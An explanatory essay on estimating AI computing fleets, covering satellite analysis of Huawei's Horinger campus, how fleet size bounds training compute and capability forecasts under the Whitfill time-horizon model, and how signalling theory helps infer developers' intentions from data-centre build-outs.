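Outside the United States, researchers often have fewer documents. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a campus in Inner Mongolia that Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has been building since 2023. It is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. The study is a good test of how much researchers can learn from images when nobody has published a chip count.

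The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The north zone's buildings have few or no cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye excluded them as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Counting buildings or floor area would have made the AI fleet look much larger. Four apparently complete buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling and a modelled total of 286 MW of IT power. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two cross-checks from the study, 304 MW from the electrical substation and 230 MW from the backup generators.

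Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) checked satellite images for signs of movement and heat to see whether the four buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts". These appear because a satellite can record different colours at slightly different moments, and a spinning blade moves in between. Three of the buildings showed signs of operation. The fourth showed none, and the report expects it to start in late December, three months after a local government announced that the building had passed a completion check.

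The same page gives only 170 MW for the three working buildings and 216 MW for all four, well below the 286 MW from the cooling model, because Epoch adjusts for empty racks. It multiplies capacity by the reported occupancy rate for the surrounding development zone, about 76%, which reduces 286 MW to 217 MW. The images show how much heat the buildings could remove if they were full, so the occupancy figure has to come from another source, and a zone-wide average may not fit Huawei's buildings.

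The number of chips is harder still to check. Cottier and Bye inferred it from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips reach a data centre four months after sale. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, and the total comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site would have taken about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible for a flagship.

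That range is much wider than the usual one for power because it includes uncertainty about which chips are inside and how many. It is still narrow enough for the study's main comparison. Horinger had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or 13% at the top of the range. Epoch put Colossus 2 at 1.112 million H100-equivalents when the study appeared. Comparing the sites by power would have given 18%, because Huawei's chips do much less computing per watt.

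Claims about Horinger's future are less well supported. In August 2026 the images showed one more building under construction, which Epoch projects will bring the site to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. One report suggests the campus could eventually have as many as 50 buildings, but Epoch calls that phase unconfirmed and leaves it out of the projection.

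## Estimating what a fleet can train and how it moves capability timelines

A fleet's computing capacity limits how large a model its users can train in a given time. The formula multiplies four numbers:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Take 1.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly the size of Colossus 2 in mid-2026, running at 35% utilisation for 100 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so:

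1.1 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The largest training run known to Epoch AI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to produce Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The example fleet could perform more than six times as much computation, and would match Grok 4's total in about 15 days.

Grok 4 may have lost the record since. Epoch still ranked it first in a September 2026 summary, but that summary may have been out of date, because it also called New Carlisle the largest data centre when Epoch's own site data already showed Colossus 2 well ahead. Developers also often keep their training compute secret. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. The example fleet would take 30 days to perform 10²⁷ FLOP.

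According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace continued from Grok 4, a frontier run would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Colossus 2, at its latest size of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could do only 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, even with nothing else running. To stay on the trend, developers would need longer runs, several sites working together, or more computation from each chip. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

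Utilisation is the least certain number in the formula. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They assume 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training rewards success. At 15% utilisation, the example's total falls to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The total also depends on the number format. A run entirely in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI uses to calculate H100-equivalents, could reach 6.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 35%.

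### Why the result is a ceiling

These figures all assume that one training run uses the whole fleet, but the same chips also serve users and run experiments, and outside customers may rent some of them. OpenAI's 2024 compute spending is the best-documented example.

| Use of compute at OpenAI, 2024 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | 0.5 |
| Other research and development | 4.5 |
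| Inference | 1.8 |

Epoch AI started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, so the last quarter's figures were still projections. The documents gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years", which Epoch assumed to be two, so it counted $2 billion. It also estimated the cost of each final training run. For GPT-4.5 it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion, so the half-billion-dollar total for all final runs is rough.

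Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the actual computation, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

By 2025 OpenAI was dividing its compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI. If final training runs still took a tenth of the research and development half, they used 5% of the fleet. Epoch estimated the fleet at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year. Running 5% of that for a full year at 35% utilisation would provide about 10²⁷ FLOP, shared among all the models OpenAI released. The whole fleet could provide five times as much in 100 days. The 5% is an average and doesn't limit any single model, because OpenAI can concentrate its chips on one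 run for a few months.

A larger fleet doesn't always lead to a larger training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to new methods of post-training, the stage that follows pre-training. Models had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From about September 2024, "reasoning" methods made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need only $20 million of pre-training, with the same spending on post-training. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and probably lacked the time, data and experiments to apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale.

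OpenAI probably still used more compute to develop GPT-5 overall than GPT-4.5, since its research and development spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training can't keep growing so fast once it takes up a large part of the budget.

The largest run doesn't always produce the best model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, although the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth exceeded three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals on benchmarks. Forecasting capability therefore requires knowing how a developer's whole research budget contributes to better models.

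### The Whitfill model

The usual measure of capability in these forecasts is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks, mostly in software, that METR estimates take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months.

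Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect that trend to compute with two equations. The first is:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, measured so that doubling A is worth as much as doubling C. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

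Rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments. A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If A grows too fast, the bottom of the fraction outgrows the top and progress slows. If A grows too slowly, progress speeds up. Growth therefore settles where the top and bottom rise together:

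Growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

At recent rates of compute growth, most of this adjustment takes only months. The first equation implies that the horizon grows by γ × (growth of C + growth of A), where γ is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1% more training compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research and development compute, substituting for A gives the main result:

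Growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research and development compute

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, so γ must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI, which gives a multiplier of about 0.89. On these figures, ten times as much compute makes the horizon about 7.7 times longer. Larger training runs alone would make it 2.8 times longer, and the rest comes from better algorithms that researchers find by running more experiments.

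The most contestable assumption is that experiments are the only input to better algorithms, so researchers, human or AI, don't appear in the second equation. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without extra hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model would stop applying if one began. In an appendix they add human researchers and find that halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45%, almost as much as before. But that version uses the growth rate of OpenAI's staff, 1.6-fold a year, and a developer can add AI researchers far faster.

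They also tested whether γ is constant, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Models within each family used nearly the same algorithms and differed mainly in training compute, which ranged over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model's compute was split between size and data. Most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the gains flattened slightly at the top. The result supports the first equation over the range tested, but it can't show whether experiments alone drive algorithmic progress, because the test held algorithms fixed.

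Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. They forecast that AI will be able to do tasks that take a person a month, with 50% reliability, in 2033, rather than in 2029 as simple extrapolation gives. For 80% reliability, their forecast is seven years later than the extrapolation.

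The harder milestone is delayed longer because more of the progress towards it happens during the slow period. Suppose growth halves two years from now. A milestone that was three years away then takes four, while one that was six years away takes ten. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays get longer, and the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

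### Testing the model against growth since 2024

Since 2024, time horizons have grown faster than the trend of doubling every seven months. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January and found a doubling time of 89 days from 2024 onwards, compared with 109 days using the old set. Doubling every 89 days means growing about 17-fold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate.

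Compute growth didn't speed up to match. By Epoch's estimates, OpenAI's fleet grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, but the share used for research and development fell from roughly three-quarters to half, so research compute grew about threefold. With the 0.89 multiplier, the Whitfill model would predict that time horizons double every eight or nine months. Anthropic's total compute grew faster, from 209,000 to 1.19 million H100-equivalents, but even that rate would double time horizons only every five or six months.

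Part of the gap may come from measurement. METR's revision lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes progress over the same period look faster. The newest models are also hard to measure because they solve many of the hardest tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that measurement was still getting harder.

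Some increases in time horizon are also easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is evidence against a model in which the same percentage increase in compute always multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

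Models crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o1, which reached 40 minutes in December 2024. The horizon kept growing fast afterwards, doubling about every three and a half months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 12 hours in February 2026. Even with the 5-hour lower limit for Opus 4.6, the doubling time is under five months. Measurement problems explain some of the acceleration, but probably not all of it.

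The new post-training methods are a likely cause of the rest. The Whitfill model treats algorithmic progress as smooth, but reasoning methods gave developers a sudden gain that needed little extra compute at first. If this gain was the main cause, growth should slow as post-training takes up more of the compute budget, and the long-run relationship with compute could still hold.

The faster growth also weakens the forecast of delays. From 12 hours in February 2026, the time horizon at 50% reliability would reach a month, which METR counts as 167 working hours, in early 2027 if it doubled every 89 days and in spring 2028 if it doubled every seven months. Either way, it would reach a month before most of OpenAI's projected slowdown, so the slowdown could delay that milestone very little. A slowdown could have more effect at 80% reliability, where the forecast delay is seven years, but METR's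 data support that forecast less well. One of the original time-horizon paper's main authors explains for METR that the fitted curve has too few parameters to estimate the 80% horizon independently of the 50% one. He also calls it "fraught" to speculate about horizons of months, since METR's tasks are self-contained and most month-long work involves other people.

### How far compute drives progress

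Forecasters who expect AI systems to take over much of AI research put less weight on the number of chips. In most simulations of the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), software accounts for most progress towards artificial general intelligence. The model starts from METR's trend and adjusts it downwards if compute or investment slows and upwards as AI systems speed up research. But once AI can write all the code, further coding improvements help less and less because the supply of chips still limits experiments. The speed of progress then depends largely on "research taste", the ability to choose informative experiments.

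Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the objection that progress needs experiments too large to run without more hardware. It concludes that there is a good chance this limit won't prevent AI research from accelerating itself, though it presents the argument as a rough note. One possible reason, from the AI Futures forecasters, is that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could move towards research that needs more thought and fewer chips.

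METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. If so, the Whitfill model leaves out an input that already matters. But Anthropic's compute was also growing very fast, which makes the two causes hard to separate. The company also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to this dispute.

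Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. The time horizon at 80% success on those tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. His data cover only a few months, so they are better evidence of the present gap between benchmarks and real work than of long-run growth. More compute may well improve benchmark scores faster than it improves useful research.

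The compute slowdown in the Whitfill forecast is based on OpenAI's spending plans, but Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that a slowdown was likely anyway because larger projects take longer. A developer can rent a few thousand GPUs almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about six months. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build. At around $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Investors who want to see returns before paying for the next step therefore have to wait longer each time.

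Epoch's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. On that estimate, a trillion-dollar fleet would arrive around 2035 instead of around 2030, the date implied by OpenAI's growth of 2.2-fold a year. Epoch acknowledged that the effect could be half as large, and that its argument fails if investors can judge returns before a model is deployed or if builders work much faster. The first Colossus cluster took only 122 days to build. Developers could also keep training compute growing for another year or two by giving training a larger share of the fleet.

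The leading companies have shown little sign of slowing down so far. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, both faster than the 2.2-fold in the original argument. But these companies are growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. If their combined compute quadrupled every year while the world's grew 2.6-fold, they would need all of the world's AI compute after about three years. As Epoch AI pointed out in May, they can keep scaling only if the whole build-out accelerates, and AI capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year. Growth probably has to slow towards the end of the decade, but there is much less evidence for Epoch's exact lead times.

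### How much to change a forecast

Forecasts that extend past trends already assume much larger fleets, so an announcement should shift them only as far as it changes expected compute. The trend for the largest single site, which doubles every seven months, implied about 880,000 H100-equivalents by July 2026. Colossus 2 had 1.1 million, or 25% more. Even if a developer's whole research fleet had exceeded expectations by that much, capability milestones would arrive only about two months earlier under the Whitfill model, assuming the same doubling time.

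The table shows the effect of a leading developer having twice the research compute that a forecast assumed. The last two columns show how much earlier a milestone arrives, depending on how fast time horizons are doubling.

| How compute affects progress | Increase in horizon | 7-month doubling | 89-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through training and better algorithms | 1.85 times | 6 months | 11 weeks |
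| Through training only | 1.37 times | 3 months | 6 weeks |

The first row follows Whitfill and colleagues. The second assumes algorithms would improve at the same rate without the extra chips, and uses only their γ of 0.454. Both rows assume the developer divides the new compute as it did before. The gain is smaller if half the new chips serve customers when the forecaster expected all of them to go to research.

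If AI systems do much of the research, no single row of the table fits, because extra chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company would use 5 to 10% of its compute to run the AI researchers, compared with 35% for their experiments and 20% for generating training data. A large fleet would still help, but the date of the milestone would depend more on how soon AI can do good research. A forecaster who holds this view should change the date more for evidence like METR's from Anthropic than for an announcement.

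For a forecaster who expects construction delays, a new fleet is mainly useful as evidence that growth will continue. Suppose the forecaster gives a 50% chance to the slowdown that delays AI's ability to do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. If progress on several large sites reduces that chance to 40%, the expected date becomes earlier by a tenth of four years, or about five months. An announcement alone should count for much less than visible construction, because the delays happen between the announcement and that stage.

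The expected opening date limits the effect further. Epoch finds that builders can complete a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, so a site announced in December 2026 with no work under way would open around the start of 2029 at the earliest. If time horizons kept doubling every 89 days, models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks almost two years before the site opened.

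## Inferring intentions from a build-out

A fleet's size limits what its users can train, but not every owner of a large fleet plans to train anything large. Companies with other aims may also build huge data centres. People often infer from a huge data centre that its owner wants to train the most powerful models, and most errors in this inference come from assuming that only a company with that aim would build one.

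### Why spending is better evidence than speech

Announcing a 10 GW campus takes little more than a press release. The announcement may attract investors and staff whether or not the company means to build, so a company with no serious plan has almost as much reason to make it as one with a plan. Spending is harder to fake. Economists call an act a costly signal if it is informative because it would be too expensive for someone without the quality or intention it suggests.

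*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account of signaling. Employers can't see how productive applicants will be, but they can see their education. In Spence's example, workers in one group are each worth 1 to an employer, and workers in another are each worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5, and it makes nobody more productive. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers would have to pay 1.5 for a raise of 1, so they don't get the education. The more productive workers would pay only 0.75, so they do, and employers are right to pay them more.

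This works only because education costs the two groups different amounts. If 1.5 units cost everyone 0.75, everyone would buy them, and employers couldn't use education to tell the groups apart.

How strongly a data centre indicates its owner's intention depends on how much worse the expense would be for a company without that intention, which may have little to do with the size of the bill. A gigawatt of AI hardware and buildings costs about $38 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, but an owner with no interest in training could rent the chips to someone else and recover much of the money. The purchase is therefore good evidence that the owner expects demand for AI computing, but weaker evidence that it will train a frontier model itself.

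Spence also pointed out that people can signal without meaning to. A developer that buys chips only to use them still reveals something about its plans. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that has applied signalling theory to AI, cautions that companies may see costs differently from governments. Outsiders can easily misjudge how much of a burden an expense would be to a company.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, separates the costs by when the sender pays them and whether they depend on what it does next. Applied to a build-out, they look like this:

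- **Sunk costs** are already paid and gone whatever happens, such as earthworks on a remote site.
- **Instalment costs** fall due later whatever happens, such as payments on a long lease.
- **Reducible costs** are paid now, but the company can offset them if it follows through. It might buy specialised training equipment and earn the money back from the resulting model.
- **Tied-hands costs** fall due only if the company backs out, such as a cancellation penalty.

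Quek tested how convincing 1,707 American adults found each kind of costly signal in an imaginary territorial dispute. Sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made a threat more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when low. The experiment measured what observers believe, so it can't show which signals are reliable.

His example of a military base shows why an announcement without committed money is weak evidence of intent. A government that announces a base has only promised to pay for it, and doesn't sink the cost until it builds. If it can back out of paying, it may need something else to make the promise believable. A developer that announces a data centre without binding contracts has the same problem.

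Published work sometimes gives such promises too much weight. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) treats actual fundraising, Mark Zuckerberg's pledge to invest "hundreds of billions" and Sam Altman's goal of producing a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week as early evidence of a new phase of expansion. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) calls the $500 billion announced for Stargate and Musk's plans for a chip factory "committed capital". Money a company has spent, money it owes under contract and money it hopes to spend should be given very different weights.

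Announcements can still be informative because AI developers make them often enough to build a reputation for honesty, unlike Spence's job applicants, who enter the market too rarely. A target from a company that usually delivers on schedule should count for more than the same target from one that doesn't.

### Rival explanations

Six aims could each produce a large build-out, and they predict different details.

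| Aim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Train frontier models | One tightly linked cluster, reserved for the developer for months | Long leases to outsiders, or many separate small clusters |
| Serve existing customers | Capacity that grows with usage and revenue | Far more capacity than customers could use |
| Rent capacity to others | Outside tenants and leases signed early | The owner uses nearly everything itself |
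| Deter competitors | Conspicuous building ahead of demand, hard to reverse | Secrecy, or plans that are cheap to cancel |
| Attract investors | Large targets around funding rounds, followed by slow construction | Steady spending when the company isn't raising money |
| Win government support | Launches with politicians, and requests for permits, power or tax breaks | Building without seeking help |

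A company can have several of these aims at once. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that capital spending at the leading technology companies pays for both training and inference, and that Meta's spending supports its superintelligence lab as well as its core business. A useful hypothesis therefore has to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be wrong, for example that Meta will use most of a particular site to train its own frontier model within two years.

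Revenue gives a rough test of whether existing customers can explain a fleet. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) uses a simple condition for an AI investment to pay for itself:

AI revenue ≥ capital spending ÷ useful life + running costs + cost of capital × capital invested

For Musk's goal of 50 million H100-equivalents, the right-hand side comes to about $360 billion a year on Epoch's figures. SpaceX's AI segment was earning about $10 billion a year in mid-2026. Revenue from existing customers is too small to explain that goal, so SpaceX must expect far more customers, have another aim, or not expect to reach it.

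The owner and the user of a site may also have different aims. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how a cloud company buys shares in a model developer, which then spends the money on the cloud company's computing. Amazon and Anthropic have such a relationship. Amazon's ownership of the New Carlisle site is therefore mainly evidence that it wants to sell computing, and Anthropic is the company to study for any training plans there.

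### Capacity as deterrence

In *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, Spence (1977) argued that existing companies can deter newcomers by holding enough capacity to make entry unprofitable, even if they leave some of it unused. Capacity deters entry partly because the investment in it is irreversible.

A threat to flood the market is less convincing than an investment already made, because carrying out the threat would usually hurt the company itself. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit 1980, first a 1979 working paper) analysed how an established firm can change what a newcomer expects by investing first.

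Suppose, using invented numbers, that the price of a unit of computing is 100 minus the number of units sold. Each unit costs 30 to build and 10 to run, and a newcomer must also pay 105 to enter. If neither the newcomer nor its rival has built anything yet, each will build and sell 20 units at a price of 60. The newcomer makes 20 on each unit, or 400 in total, which leaves a profit of 295 after the entry cost.

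Suppose the incumbent has already built 40 units. It can't recover the building cost of 30 per unit, so it compares the price only with the running cost of 10, and its most profitable choice is to sell all 40 even after the newcomer arrives. The newcomer's best option is then to sell 10 units at a price of 50, which earns 100 and doesn't cover the cost of entry, so it stays out. If the incumbent had only threatened to build 40 units, the newcomer would have known that the incumbent would do better to build 20 once the newcomer was there.

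Without the threat of a rival, the incumbent would have built 30 units, so deterrence makes the fleet a third larger. Because the incumbent uses all 40 units even after the newcomer gives up, a busy data centre doesn't rule out deterrence.

The threat fails if the incumbent has another use for its capacity. If it could rent out any unit for 30 more than the running cost, using that unit for its own sales would again cost 40 in all, counting the lost rent, so it would cut back when the newcomer arrived. A company trying to keep rivals out of the market for AI models has this problem because it can rent its chips to almost anyone.

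Chip owners compete in the market for computing by renting out their chips. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) argues that companies that have already paid for their fleets should set prices low enough to deter new competitors but above the cost of running the chips. It cites SpaceX's Colossus leases and Meta Compute, Meta's infrastructure initiative, as early signs of this strategy. But the leases alone are weak evidence, because a company with spare chips would lease them even if it weren't trying to deter competitors.

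Later theory makes deterrence somewhat more plausible for AI. *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity* (Robles, 2000) found that unused capacity can deter rivals when demand is going to grow. *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen et al., 2000) traces deterrence to the time companies need to build, which is about two years for a gigawatt-scale data centre. A newcomer can also use capacity to attack an incumbent. In *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* (Ramey), the newcomer commits to so much capacity that it drives the incumbent out. This fits xAI's position when it built Colossus 1 better than deterrence does.

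Evidence from other industries gives less support to the idea that companies build excess capacity to deter rivals. Incumbents rarely did so across 38 chemical product industries. Uncertain demand also makes deterrence more expensive, and few markets are as uncertain as the AI market. Deterrence is probably best treated as an unlikely motive that becomes more plausible only if a company builds well beyond its own needs and locks itself into using the capacity.

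### How rivalry inflates fleets

Competition can enlarge fleets even when no developer is trying to keep rivals out. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* imagines the world's only AI company, run by someone certain that AI would be as transformational as the internet. Such a company would build slowly, waiting for revenue and for lessons from its first designs. The present pace therefore reflects fear of rivals as well as belief in the technology.

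Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, models the fear of falling behind as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best by investing heavily whatever the others do, though all might be better off if they all invested less. He assumes that falling behind threatens a large company's existence, while overinvesting costs it only money. This assumption seems right for a developer whose only product is its models, but less so for Amazon or Google, which have other profitable businesses.

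The most quantitative model is in *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper that the economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul wrote at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. In the model, companies compete for a few dominant positions and ignore how their spending harms one another's chances. Using figures from company accounts and disclosed deals, the model estimates investment at about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times that level when demand responds less to price.

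If spending is 1.5 times what would be best for society, a third of it is excess. The model doesn't show how much a lone company would have built. Fortune (2026) reports a related result from the BIS's annual report, in which competition reduces the sector's total payoff after investment costs and could make it negative.

Competition can also weaken the incentive to build larger fleets. *Power Couple?* (2026) models a developer whose revenue and costs both rise with the capability it chooses. The main version assumes concentrated profits, which give the developer a strong reason to push towards the frontier. Adding competitors to the model can reduce what each company earns from extra capability. Whether competition enlarges fleets therefore depends on how much of the market the winner takes, which nobody yet knows for AI.

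Other models deal with races to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving each company more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of AGI. It can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on how companies divide resources between speed and safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states competing to deploy AGI and assumes that waiting improves safety, with diminishing returns.

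Models of an AI race assume that the companies in it want AGI. They can help predict what racing companies would do, but a large build-out that matches the prediction doesn't confirm the assumption, because ordinary competition for customers would also lead to large build-outs.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies signalling theory more directly. It reverses games in which a state tries to prove that it would fight, so that a state developing powerful AI tries to prove that it wouldn't use the advantage to dominate another. The rival can't observe the state's intentions and has to judge them from its signals, using the four kinds of cost that Quek describes. A fleet is a poor signal of restraint because a state that meant to dominate would want the chips at least as much as a restrained one.

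### The likelihood-ratio test

All of this comes down to one comparison: how much more probable is the evidence if the developer has the intention than if it doesn't? The answer is called a likelihood ratio, and it enters Bayes' rule as follows:

New odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence with the intention ÷ probability without it)

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer sees a 50% chance that a developer intends to train its own frontier model at a site. The developer then announces a huge target. If 80% of developers with that intention would announce such a target, and 60% of those without it would too, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33. The announcement raises the probability of the intention from 50% to only 57%.

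Later the developer finishes a cluster and reserves it for its own training. If the probability of this is 60% for developers who have the intention and 10% for those who don't, the likelihood ratio is 6, which on its own would raise a 50% probability of intent to 86%. Developers who have the intention are less likely to have a finished, reserved cluster than to make an announcement, because projects run late. The cluster is still far better evidence than the announcement, because developers without the intention rarely have one.

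| Evidence (illustrative) | With the intention | Without it | Ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced target | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 57% |
| No announced target | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Reserved training cluster | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% |
| No such cluster | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 31% |

On these figures, silence is more informative than an announcement. If nearly everyone announces, the company that doesn't stands out.

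The probability "without the intention" is an average over the rival explanations, and it is the easiest number to get wrong. The 0.1 for a reserved cluster might be the average of 0.15 for a company serving customers and 0.05 for one renting out chips, if the two are equally likely. An observer who forgot about companies that train small models for their own products would set this probability too low and become overconfident.

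The starting odds also matter. An observer might begin at 1 to 20 for a property company entering the AI business, and even a likelihood ratio of 6 would then raise the probability to only 23%.

Observers can multiply likelihood ratios only for evidence that is independent once the intention is known. Ten articles repeating a target from one press release are one piece of evidence. Multiplying the odds by 1.33 for each article would wrongly raise them more than seventeenfold.

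### Small fleets and small ambitions

A company's fleet reflects what it can afford and is allowed to buy as well as what it wants, so a small fleet doesn't prove small ambitions. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, so a Chinese developer may have few of them however ambitious it is. Even Huawei's Horinger campus has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

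Suppose, again for illustration, that 90% of ambitious Chinese developers and 95% of unambitious ones have small fleets. The ratio is 0.95, so a small fleet lowers the probability that a developer is ambitious from 50% to 49%. For a rich American company that can buy GPUs freely, the figures might be 10% and 70%, and a small fleet would lower the probability from 50% to about 13%.

Spence distinguishes signals, which the sender can change, such as education, from indices, which the sender can't change, such as age. To the extent that export law fixes the size of a Chinese fleet, that size is an index and reveals little about what the developer wants.

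The choices a constrained developer can still make, such as how much of the available supply it buys and how it divides its chips, are better evidence of its intentions. Denain and Wu estimate that Z.ai and MiniMax devoted a larger share of their research budgets to final training runs than OpenAI did, although their budgets were smaller.

A developer's own fleet can also understate how much computing it can use, because many developers rent chips too. Most large American companies use AI through other companies' services, which is why *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds their adoption largely disconnected from capital spending. Apple, which the paper describes as relatively cautious, has plenty of money and faces no export controls at home. Its low spending is therefore evidence that it doesn't want a giant fleet, but not that it cares little about AI.

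A small fleet can also suit an ambition other than training frontier models. *Memory Scarcity* argues that a country such as Japan could capture most of AI's economic value by running open models efficiently on domestic hardware, without paying for frontier training.

### The most useful observations

Who uses a site is the most useful single piece of evidence about the developer's intentions. If the developer reserves it for its own training teams, that favours the first explanation in the table, while a long lease to a competitor is strong evidence against that explanation for the leased part. Anthropic's use of Colossus 2 shows demand for that capacity, but it makes the site weaker evidence of SpaceX's own training plans. Tenants can change quickly, so the date of the evidence matters.

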